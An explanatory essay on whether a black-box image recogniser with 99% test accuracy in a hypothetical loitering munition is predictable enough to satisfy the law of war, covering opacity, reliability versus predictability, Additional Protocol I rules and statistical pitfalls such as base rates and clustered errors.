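# Is a Black-Box Weapon That Is Right 99% of the Time Predictable Enough for Military Use?

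## What do "black box", "reliable" and "predictable" mean?

Armed forces use machine learning, software that programmers train on examples instead of writing out rule by rule, to pick out vehicles, aircraft and people in pictures from drones and other sensors. Some of this software advises soldiers about what to attack, and some could steer a weapon to a target with no further human decision. Much of it is a black box, meaning that its users can see what goes in and what comes out, but they and often its makers cannot follow how it turns one into the other. A black box may still score very well in tests. Officials who buy weapons and commanders who use them then have to judge whether a good score makes up for not knowing how the system works. Their answer depends on a few words that engineers, lawyers and diplomats use in different senses.

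A hypothetical weapon helps to distinguish these terms. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives on it and explodes. Suppose that one carries a camera and an image recogniser, a program that labels each vehicle in view as military or civilian. In tests, the recogniser labelled 99% of images correctly. A crew launches the munition over a stretch of enemy-held road, and it attacks the first vehicle that the recogniser labels "military".

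The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, would class this munition as an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines such a system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The crew chose the road and the launch time but not the vehicle, and they cannot know exactly when or where the explosion will come. The same recogniser could instead form part of a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person. It would then draw a box marked "military" around a truck on an operator's screen, and no attack would happen until the operator acted. The recogniser and its test score would be the same in both systems.

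Autonomy in this sense does not require machine learning. In a 2017 study cited by the ICRC, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 154 existing weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 used automatic target recognition only to help a human operator decide. The 49 autonomous weapons generally ran on simple hand-written rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that policy and treaties still fail to separate such conventional weapons from those built on modern AI. The distinction matters here because what users don't know about a hand-written rule differs from what they don't know about a trained recogniser.

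### How a recogniser learns, and why nobody can read the result

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. A colour picture 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 40,000 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 120,000 numbers. The recogniser is a very long formula that turns those numbers into two scores, one for "military" and one for "civilian". The picture gets the label with the higher score.

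Between the two ends lie many layers of small, similar calculations, which together make up a neural network. In a common design, each unit takes some numbers from the layer before it, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies them by numbers of its own, w₁ to wₙ, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum on if it is above zero. Otherwise it passes on zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

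The w's are the weights. A large recogniser has millions of them, and they start as random numbers, so at first the labels are no better than guesses.

Training consists of adjusting the weights. People first label a large number of photographs by hand, which is why engineers call the method supervised learning. The training program runs some of these photographs through the formula, compares the scores with the human labels and calculates a single number for the error. It then uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with more photographs until the error stops falling. Developers normally set aside a random part of the labelled photographs for testing, as *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes. The munition's 99% is its accuracy on test photographs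 of this kind, which were not used in training.

Nobody writes down what a military vehicle looks like at any stage. An older type of air-defence system fires if an incoming object's speed and trajectory meet set criteria, and an engineer who reads that rule knows how the system will respond to an object it has never been tested on. An engineer can also print out the recogniser's weights, and could in principle redo the whole calculation by hand, but no single weight represents a gun barrel or a red cross on a roof. Each weight contributes slightly to many judgements, and the engineer has no description shorter than the calculation itself of which vehicles the recogniser will classify as "military".

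The weights may also capture something other than what the developers intended. The ICRC gives the example of a program trained on pictures of cats on chairs, which might recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label a chair as a cat. It attributes such errors to what it calls the semantic gap, meaning that the program matches patterns of pixel values and has no concept of a cat as an animal. An image-recognition program can therefore outperform people on a set of test images and still make mistakes that no person would make.

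If a neural network's training stops before the weapon goes into service, as it does in most civilian uses, its weights stay fixed and the same program will give the same image the same label every time, although such networks are often thought to be erratic. It is harder to predict how the network will label images it has not yet processed, and nearly all the images from a camera over a real road are new. Systems that keep learning in use are less predictable still, because a test is weak evidence about a program that has since changed. The munition in the example has fixed weights, so it is the easier case.

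### Opacity, and the words for its absence

People may also be unable to understand a system for reasons unrelated to neural networks. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes the researcher Jenna Burrell's classification of three kinds of opacity, which she found writers had often conflated. Opacity is "intentional" when somebody deliberately conceals the workings, "illiterate" when only experts could understand them, and "intrinsic" when it comes from a basic mismatch between how humans and algorithms interpret the world.

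A weapon may be a black box because the manufacturer keeps its code and data secret, which disclosure would fix, or because the user lacks training, which a course can fix. Neither remedy helps when the system depends on millions of weights that even the manufacturer's engineers cannot explain.

Military systems can be opaque in all of these ways at once. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes "internal transparency", what a military's own operators can know about a system, from "external transparency", which would let other states or outside auditors examine it. States have reasons to keep a system secret from outsiders, including the fear that an enemy who knows how it works could feed it corrupted data. But a government's own weapons inspectors can have full access and good training. Whatever remains opaque to them is intrinsic to the system, and it makes the weapon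 a black box in the sense that matters for its approval.

Several near-synonyms describe the opposite of opacity. Understandability is how far people can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does. It depends on the people as well as the system, so a developer may understand a recogniser far better than the infantry officer who launches the weapon. Explainability is how far someone can account for the system's outputs in terms its users can follow. Marijan notes that technical writers distinguish this from interpretability, which means that the operators themselves understand how a model works and the reasoning behind particular decisions. Traceability, a weaker property, is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, software versions and steps that led to an output. With excellent traceability, investigators of a mistaken strike might recover the exact image, the version of the recogniser,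 the training photographs and a "military" score of 0.97, but still have no idea why the score was so high.

Understandability entered the debate about autonomous weapons largely alongside predictability. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studied the two together because there was still "significant ambiguity" about what either word meant for an intelligent system, according to *Mystery Machines* (2020), its announcement of the study. The study, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the common view that AI should do what people expect of it, and for intelligible reasons. A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. The study also asks what level of each is appropriate "in any given instance of use", which treats both as matters of degree that vary with the task.

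### What reliability leaves out

The ICRC's distinction between reliability and predictability is the most useful one for judging the 99% figure. Reliability, in its usage, is a measure of how often, over many uses, a system fails to function as intended, whether through malfunctions or unintended effects. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will perform in a particular circumstance, such as a single launch over a certain road with whatever traffic is on it that afternoon.

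The ICRC further divides predictability into a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a weapon is predictable if the user knows the process by which it carries out its task, while in the broad sense the user must know the outcome, including the effects on anyone nearby. The ICRC holds that both affect whether a commander can comply with the law, since it is hard to meet legal duties in an attack without being able to foresee its consequences.

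An anti-personnel landmine may be highly reliable, detonating every time something above a certain weight presses on it. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense, because anyone can understand the mechanism. Yet the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that home in on radar signals. The crew knows what kind of signal will trigger an attack, but may not know which radar the weapon will find, where that radar is or whether civilians are beside it.

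A weapon can also be predictable but unreliable. If the munition's recogniser labelled every vehicle "civilian" in fog, and the munition operated in a valley that was foggy two days out of five, it would fail often. But its crew would know that it fails in fog and would not launch it on foggy days.

A system's results can be predictable even if nobody understands how it produces them. Suppose a neural network sorts two kinds of metal bracket on a factory belt, always under the same lamp and at the same distance. After a few million brackets, the staff know what it will do with the next one, though none of them could say what it responds to. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, argues in its podcast on the subject that users need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it they lose predictability. The factory example shows that this is not true everywhere,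 but it is much more plausible where conditions keep changing, because past cases are then a poor guide to the next one and users need some other basis for prediction.

It makes little sense to call a weapon predictable without saying where it will be used. The ICRC stresses that predictability and reliability both depend on the surroundings and the difficulty of the task, so neither is a fixed property of a design. A commander who knows that there is only one radar within fifty kilometres can predict quite well what a radar-seeking weapon will do. Limits on the area and length of a flight also help, because they narrow what the weapon can encounter. They help less with a learned recogniser, because the crew of the camera-guided munition doesn't know what it will encounter or what it will react to, while the crew of the radar-seeking weapon lacks only the first piece of knowledge.

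### Degrees of predictability

An advocate of the munition could object that this standard is impossible to meet, since nobody knows in advance exactly where an artillery shell will land either. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist of technology, addressed the states that discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (Wallach, 2016). He acknowledged that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and said that predictability comes in degrees, which can in theory be expressed as a probability. For a weapon, he took predictability to mean that it will behave as anticipated and produce the intended result, within the limits of the task it was designed for.

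If predictability is a probability, a commander needs to know the probability for the case at hand, but a 99% test score is an average across all the test cases. Suppose the recogniser is right 99.9% of the time on open road and 90% of the time on village streets. If ten out of every eleven test images show open road and one shows a village street, the overall score is 99%, which understates its accuracy on open road and overstates it on village streets.

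Wallach went further and argued that learning and growing autonomy can make a system more accurate at certain tasks but less predictable in its overall performance. He offered this as a general lesson about complex systems and gave no measurements. The observation alone is not enough to support the broad prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that he concluded was needed. Still, his account of how the term "predictability" came into use is helpful. Engineers had long judged weapons by their reliability, and people began to ask for a definition of predictability only when reliability was no longer a sufficient measure for machines with some capacity to learn.

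Researchers who study AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing code or managing databases, have recently made the same complaint. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same few tasks and the other fails at random. The same is true of recognisers for the munition. Suppose two of them are each wrong once in a hundred images. One errs only on vehicles under tarpaulins, so a commander can forbid its use where there are any. The other's errors follow no pattern that anyone has found, so the commander can only accept the error rate.

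Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety, whereas the ICRC contrasts the two. Rabanser and colleagues also define predictability more specifically, as whether a system's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. They divide this into calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated system is right in about 80% of the cases in which it reports 80% confidence. A system with good discrimination reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same two measures and warns that a system may do well on one and badly on the other.

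The munition could do this if its recogniser gave every label a confidence of 99%. Those confidences would be perfectly calibrated over the test set, since 99% of the labels are right. They would also be useless to the crew, because the wrong labels would have the same confidence as the right ones. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score as their summary measure of predictability, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The munition would score about 0.99. When errors are rare, a system can score close to 1 on such a measure without giving any sign of which label is wrong.

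A crew may still feel confident that they can predict what a weapon will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) uses the term "perceived predictability" for how well users think they can foresee a system's behaviour. Most of the 20 people first questioned for the study brought up prediction unprompted when asked what it means to understand an AI system. Perceived predictability describes the user rather than the system, so it can grow with every successful flight, whether or not anyone could have said beforehand which flight would go wrong.

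A catalogue of publications from UNIDIR (2021) describes failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate" as "known unknowns". If tests have measured the failure rate properly, users know how many errors to expect, but not where or when they will happen. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, raises the legal question of whether acceptable answers in tests are enough to justify using a system in operations if its method remains unknown. For the munition over the road, the question is whether a high success rate can substitute for knowing what the system will do next.

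## What does the law of war require?

No rule of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, specifically addresses software that nobody can explain, so lawyers have to apply the rules that states wrote for attacks in general. For the munition over the road, the most important of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Much of its law on attacks is also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

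### The rules for an attack

Article 48's principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only the military ones. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. A tank meets this definition by its nature, but a delivery van meets it only through its use. A van full of mortar shells can therefore be a lawful target even though it looks like any other van. The munition's recogniser classifies vehicles by appearance, which works fairly well for tanks but poorly for vans.

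Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, meaning those of a kind that strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Article 51(5) adds bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target.

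The same paragraph contains the principle of proportionality, which forbids an attack that "may be expected" to cause incidental civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage "anticipated". IHL therefore does not forbid every attack that kills civilians.

Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from the attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military as well as humanitarian considerations.

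Article 36, after which the British organisation is named, applies much earlier. Before adopting a new weapon, a state must conduct a weapons review to determine whether the law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

None of these articles contains the word "predictable" or a figure for accuracy. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that IHL sets no express level of reliability or predictability, such as a maximum failure rate, and found no threshold for accuracy in recognising targets. Their report draws on states' submissions to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and on a workshop with 27 legal experts in November 2022. They also note that the duty to review weapons is not customary law, so it does not bind states outside the Protocol,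 though many of those states regard reviews as good practice.

### How a duty to predict follows

Lawyers derive a predictability requirement from the treaty's references to the future. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article in the *Journal of Future Robot Life* about opaque AI in weapons, bases its version on the words "may be expected" and "anticipated". Under this wording, proportionality compares two forecasts that the commander must make before the attack. If the commander makes them reasonably and in good faith, an accident that kills civilians does not make the attack unlawful. Good luck does not make an unlawful attack lawful either, so a gunner who fires a shell blindly towards a town has launched an indiscriminate attack even if the shell lands on a tank.

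A crew that fires a guided missile at a truck it can see has picked the target. It can check what the truck is, count the people nearby and estimate how many the explosion would kill. The munition's crew has picked only a stretch of road and a launch time. It has to forecast civilian harm from what is likely to be on the road and how the recogniser is likely to respond to it. If the crew has no idea how the recogniser will respond, it cannot estimate that harm and so cannot weigh it against the military advantage, which the law requires it to do.

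Similar reasoning applies to the other rules. The crew can direct the munition at a military objective only to the extent that they know what it will attack. A planner who must choose the less harmful of two weapons needs to predict the harm from each. Before a weapon enters service, a state's reviewer has to foresee how it will behave in all the uses the state intends. Bruun and colleagues write that, on a common reading of the rules, compliance implies an ability to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well.

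The recogniser's accuracy covers only part of this forecast. Suppose an ammunition truck is standing outside a bakery with twenty people in the queue, and the recogniser correctly labels the truck as military. The attack may still be disproportionate, because a label of "military" or "civilian" contains no information about bystanders. Even if the recogniser were never wrong, the commander would have to judge proportionality beforehand for every place along the road where a military vehicle might appear, or confine the flight to a stretch with no civilians.

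The derivation convincingly shows that commanders must be able to foresee outcomes, which is predictability in the ICRC's broad sense. It does not settle how confident they must be, or whether anyone must know the process inside the weapon. Long experience under steady conditions can also support a forecast, as it did for the staff who watched a neural network sort metal brackets.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

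If a reviewer finds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, the state may not use it at all. More often, the weapon is lawful in some settings, and the legality of each attack depends on how a commander uses it. *Algorithmic fog of war* gives the example of dropping precision-guided bombs on an entire civilian neighbourhood because one flat holds a store of weapons, which is unlawful even though the bombs themselves are lawful weapons.

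Few weapons are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol named bacteriological weapons as an obvious case. In a 2007 judgment, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. People understood how the rocket worked, so a weapon can fail the legal test without being a black box.

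It is harder to say whether being a black box is enough to make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. On a desert road that an army has closed to civilian traffic, the munition could hardly hit a civilian vehicle, however badly its recogniser performed. On a village street on market day, the same munition with the same 99% accuracy could kill dozens of people. This makes it difficult to call the munition itself indiscriminate, and several experts at the 2022 workshop thought that the ban on indiscriminate use was the main legal restraint on autonomous weapons generally. The participants agreed that the law already prohibits weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves.

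They disagreed about weapons that keep learning after deployment. At least a handful considered these indiscriminate by nature because users could not assess a system that had changed since it was tested. A few others replied that learning might make a weapon more reliable, provided the state had tested and reviewed this ability beforehand.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, sets out the case against such weapons in more detail. Their developers may be unable to predict how they will eventually behave, and a supervisor who cannot follow their reasoning has no way to notice that a decision is going wrong. She writes that this arguably makes them unlawful under the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians. Yet she goes on to reject the conclusion that the law must therefore insist on human control. Whether human intervention protects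 civilians is, in her view, a question of fact, and a supervisor might override a counterintuitive decision that would have saved lives. (Her example has a slip in it: the target that the supervisor prefers causes fewer deaths than the machine's choice, where the argument needs it to cause more.)

In place of human control, Hua adopts a test from another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, under which a learning weapon is lawful if its compliance with IHL is reasonably predictable. Only behaviour that affects compliance has to be predictable, so a weapon could take a surprising route over empty desert and still pass. Hua treats this test as a minimum and adds that, where feasible, states should program such weapons for "optimal" predictability, meaning the highest achievable probability of compliance. She bases this addition on military necessity, which permits only the harm needed to achieve a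 legitimate military purpose.

Her test is sensible, but it is hard to see how a weapon that continues to learn could pass it. Someone has to estimate the probability of compliance, and the estimate goes out of date as the weights change. Hua uses AlphaGo Zero as her example of what such systems might achieve. The program taught itself Go by playing against itself and found moves that people had not considered. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program always learned from a correct score. A weapon on a battlefield will often get no reliable signal that it has killed the wrong person. The munition in the example avoids this problem because its weights are fixed, and whether it passes Schuller's test depends on what "reasonably predictable" means.

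### How much uncertainty the law allows

IHL does not require certainty. Participants in the United Nations talks and the 2022 workshop have proposed that a user should be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of a weapon's effects, or should only have to assess the available information in good faith. None of these standards specifies a percentage. *Algorithmic fog of war*, drawing on earlier legal writers, proposes a stricter test, under which a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform in an unforeseeable way. The article also accepts that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon illegal. It urges states to consider a quantitative standard for opaque systems. Until they have one, nobody can say whether one error in every hundred labels is a remote possibility.

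Under the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian, and a similar presumption protects objects normally in civilian use. According to the ICRC's commentary, even slight doubt obliges a commander to seek more information. Doubt more plausibly means a sign that something is wrong in the case at hand, such as a blurred image or a low confidence score, than the recogniser's known error rate of 1%. If that error rate put every label in slight doubt, the recogniser could never be the only basis for an attack. Human observers make mistakes too, and armies do not treat every sighting as doubtful for that reason.

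Engineers could program the munition to hold fire when the recogniser's confidence falls below a set level. The workshop's participants largely accepted this as an extra safeguard, though not as a replacement for human judgement. It would work only if the recogniser tends to give its wrong labels lower confidence than its correct ones.

Lawyers also disagree about what the user has to foresee. Bruun and colleagues report that some experts think the user need only know the type of target and the area where the weapon may attack, a position the United States has taken. Others argue that the user must know when and where the attack will occur. The disagreement stems from the phrase "specific military objective" in Article 51(4). The phrase traditionally meant one person or object the attacker had identified, but some lawyers now read it as covering a class of targets, such as tanks.

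Whether an attacker may target a class of objects, or must identify a particular one, matters more for the munition than its test score. If a specific enough class is sufficient, "military vehicles on this stretch of road this afternoon" may be a lawful objective, and the recogniser's accuracy becomes important. If the attacker must identify one particular vehicle, the launch is unlawful even with a perfect recogniser. The broader reading seems more workable, since the narrower one would rule out autonomous target selection even where there are no civilians. But the broader reading also transfers to the software a choice that attackers used to make themselves, which makes it more important to know which objects the software includes in the class.

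The law on accidents is also unsettled. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike on civilians does not violate IHL if it resulted from an unforeseen error and the attacker had taken sufficient care. A measured error rate does not fit this description well. The crew did not foresee that the munition would hit this particular minibus, but its manual may have stated that about one label in a hundred would be wrong. Much then depends on the care the crew took, such as whether it chose a road with little civilian traffic, and on whether a weapon with a human observer was available. In this respect, an army that knows its weapon's error rate has a heavier burden than one whose weapon malfunctions in an unprecedented way.

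### Does anyone have to know how the weapon works?

*Algorithmic fog of war* makes the most direct case that opacity is itself a legal problem, but the strength of its claim varies. The introduction calls AI with no degree of interpretability "inconsistent" with states' obligations, while the abstract says its use "could violate" international law. The conclusion first says that "an argument could be made" for the claim, then calls it clear that sacrificing all interpretability for performance would not conform with IHL. The article's arguments support the cautious version better than the firm one.

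The law's requirements apply throughout a weapon's life. Before a state adopts a weapon, testers cannot try every situation it might meet, so they need some view of how it works to find out whether it has learned the task or only appears to have. Before an attack, the commander must judge how the surroundings, other people and enemy countermeasures will affect the weapon. After a violation, international humanitarian law (IHL) requires the state to act to prevent another, but investigators who cannot find the cause may be unable to remove it.

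The argument about commanders does not require much transparency. The article concedes that commanders lack the time and training to study an algorithm when lives are at stake, and that they need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the situation. Knowing how the weapon's outputs vary with its inputs would probably be enough. The article cites the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later analysis found that the designers had not focused enough on finding the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know of them either. Better testing and instructions might have prevented those losses, even if the system's internal calculations had been no easier to follow.

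Participants in the 2022 workshop took a similar view. Several thought that the law could not require users to understand the programming in technical depth, but they expected users to know what categories of people or objects the weapon could attack, what influences whether and when it attacks, how the environment affects it, and how likely it is to misidentify a target. Users should also know how to intervene and what affects whether the attack is lawful. The munition's crew would struggle to say what influences whether it attacks. They know that it attacks vehicles the recogniser labels "military", but not whether a tarpaulin, a roof rack or the colour of the road affects the label.

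The argument about violations is stronger. If a user could not have foreseen what an opaque weapon would do, a court may be unable to prove the knowledge or intent required for a criminal conviction, and a state could benefit from keeping its commanders ignorant. But a state can still fulfil its duty to prevent a repetition by withdrawing the weapon, as the article acknowledges. Opacity makes that duty harder to fulfil, since one unexplained error could require withdrawing a whole fleet, but it does not follow that every launch before the error was unlawful.

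The opposite position is that IHL regulates what attackers do and what they can expect to happen, not how a weapon reaches its decisions. Heller's (2023) *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* supplies much of the argument for this position, although it answers critics who believe that only humans can comply with IHL and does not discuss opaque software as such. Heller, a professor of international law, argues that distinction usually depends on outward signs. A soldier is a lawful target because of a uniform and ceases to be one after raising his hands in surrender, whatever he privately intends. Machines are increasingly well suited to recognising uniforms and raised hands.

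Heller also objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and subject to biases that training does little to remove. In an experiment he describes, experienced naval air-defence officers showed the same biases as trainees. He favours "meaningful human certification" over human control during an attack. People would decide beforehand, away from the fighting, whether a class of targets is lawful and whether the weapon can carry out the task at least as well as human soldiers. A black box could be certified under this approach. Nobody asks an infantryman to explain how his brain recognises a tank, so a weapon that recognises tanks more reliably should not need an explanation either.

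His evidence that machines have reached this standard is weak. He cites a commercial system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, which is about as good as human performance but still means roughly one mistake in every 19 pictures. He also cites a security product that detects certain types of weapon with almost 95% accuracy. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, where objects may be burnt, half hidden or deliberately disguised. He concedes that machines cannot make some judgements, such as recognising that children with realistic toy guns are playing, and that proportionality will be difficult for them in some environments.

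Certification also requires prediction, because a certifier has to judge how the weapon will perform next year on roads that nobody has photographed. If test results are good evidence of that performance, Heller's approach works and the certifier can satisfy the law without knowing how the recogniser reaches its labels. If they are not, the certifier needs other grounds for confidence, and that knowledge is an obvious candidate. The lawyers' disagreement about opacity therefore depends largely on how well test scores predict performance under new conditions, which is a question for engineers.

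### Right answers for wrong reasons

William Boothby raised the issue in almost these terms in June 2026, in a list of ten questions for the Lieber Institute written after a legal conference at US Cyber Command. He first asks whether a process can count as discriminating, in the sense of Article 51(4), if nobody can explain its outcome. He then asks whether good test results are enough. He worries that a system may have reached the right answers in testing for the wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrous ones. The munition's recogniser could have this problem if it had learned to associate military vehicles with muddy tracks. It would score well on test photographs with the same pattern and then select a farmer's lorry on a muddy track.

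Boothby does not claim that the law already answers this. He recognizes that a rule permitting only autonomous weapons whose processes can be explained would make some existing or foreseeable capabilities illegal, and that a state fighting for survival would probably pursue them anyway. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set the required level based on a system's function and the consequences of failure.

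He partly answers Heller on human error. People also make mistakes, and probably more as the pace of war increases, but others can usually identify, understand and learn from those mistakes. With an AI system, they may find out what went wrong too late, or never. So the comparison with human soldiers should include how soon an army can stop an error from recurring, as well as how often each errs. A soldier who mistakes a farm lorry for a troop carrier can tell his unit what misled him. If the munition makes the same mistake, every other munition with the same software may repeat it the next day.

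Boothby extends the problem to decision-support systems and asks whether a human decision is "tainted" if it relies on an output that nobody can explain. He provisionally answers that commanders are entitled to assume that the systems their state issues to them are lawful, within the limits set by the weapons review and the accompanying instructions. This is reasonable for an officer who cannot test a neural network, but it leaves most of the responsibility with the reviewer. The reviewer normally considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, and must decide whether tests under those circumstances, such as the one the munition passed with 99%, are good enough evidence of how it will perform in them.

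## What does "99% right" measure, and can tests show it?

The munition's 99% is its accuracy, the share of its labels in the test that were correct. If the recogniser labels a civilian vehicle "military" (a false positive), the munition attacks that vehicle. If it labels a military vehicle "civilian" (a false negative), the target escapes. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so two recognisers could both score 99% even if one made only false positives and the other only false negatives.

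Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* observes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If the munition mistook an empty lorry or a full school bus for a target, either error would count as one false positive.

A commander who has to distinguish civilian from military objects needs to know the recogniser's precision, which is the share of the vehicles it flags as military that really are military. Precision can be far lower than accuracy when most of the traffic is civilian.

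### Rare targets

Suppose the recogniser correctly labels 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones, and that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles using the road are military. It flags 99 of the military vehicles as military, but also 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Half of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it labels 99% of all the vehicles correctly.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Accuracy | Precision |
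|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 99% | about 9% |

In general, if m is the share of vehicles that are military, s the share of military vehicles that the recogniser labels correctly, and f the share of civilian vehicles that it labels wrongly, then

precision = ms / (ms + (1 − m)f)

Statisticians call m the base rate. When it is low, even a small f produces many false positives, because so many of the vehicles are civilian. The munition attacks the first vehicle that the recogniser flags. If vehicles arrive in random order, that vehicle has a 50% chance of being civilian when 100 in 10,000 are military, and about a 91% chance when only ten are.

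A useless program can even score high on accuracy. If 1% of the traffic is military, a program that labels every vehicle "civilian" is 99% accurate and never finds a target. Another common measure, the ROC curve, plots the share of real targets that a system finds against its false-positive rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that ROC curves can also mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. The curve doesn't show the base rate, so the munition's curve would look the same whether most of the traffic was military or almost none of it was.

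To reach 99% precision on the road with 100 military vehicles, the recogniser could wrongly flag only one civilian vehicle in 9,900, which is about a hundredth of its actual rate. The commander could also choose a road with a higher share of military vehicles. In a closed military zone where nine vehicles in ten are military, the same recogniser's precision would be about 99.9%. Precision therefore depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the weapon itself, so a manufacturer cannot quote a precision figure without saying what traffic it assumes.

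### Errors over many decisions

An error rate that sounds low for one decision soon adds up. If each decision has a chance p of being wrong, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th decision. An army that flew the munition 1,000 times, with 100 vehicles in view on each flight, could expect about 1,000 wrong labels.

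The calculation depends on what counts as a decision. Control software often runs 10 to 100 times a second, and a recogniser that labelled ten video frames a second would produce 100 labels in ten seconds. Successive frames of the same truck are nearly identical, so the recogniser will probably be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. The 63% chance of at least one error in 100 decisions assumes that errors are independent, so it does not apply to these labels. A vehicle is a better unit than a frame, though errors may still be related within a convoy, because its vehicles may share the same dust and light.

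### When errors cluster

A recogniser that is perfect in 98% of conditions and right only half the time in the other 2%, perhaps when the sun is low, would be right 99% of the time on average (0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 50%). If each flight took place in a single condition and passed 100 vehicles, then out of 100 flights, 98 would have no errors and two would have about 50 each. If the errors fell at random instead, the total would still be about 100, but about 63 flights would have at least one.

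A crew that knows low sun makes the munition unreliable can wait an hour. Without that knowledge, it may fire on an evening when the munition is right no more than half the time, even if the munition's record up to then has been perfect.

The average also changes with the mix of conditions in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will give an accuracy of 94%, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs will give 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Weighting the results of either test to match that ratio would also give 90.7%.

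Wiesbrock, who works on testing for automated trains, also shows how a system can meet a strict average requirement while failing one group of people. In his example, the rules allow a system to miss a person on the track once in 100 million cases. The system misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate. He concludes that testers must check the requirement for each group separately.

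His general remedy is to describe the system's intended surroundings in detail, estimate how often each combination of conditions occurs, and draw test cases in those proportions. Testers should keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for every case in a class. He concedes that nobody can realistically do this systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. A black box makes the task harder because testers have to guess which conditions matter, and a roof rack is a less obvious candidate than low sun. The proportions are also harder to estimate for a war than for a railway, since the enemy has some control over them.

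### Confidence scores

A crew could manage without a list of the conditions in which the recogniser performs poorly if it reported low confidence whenever it met one of them. Its confidence would need to be well calibrated and to discriminate well, meaning that it is lower for wrong labels than for right ones.

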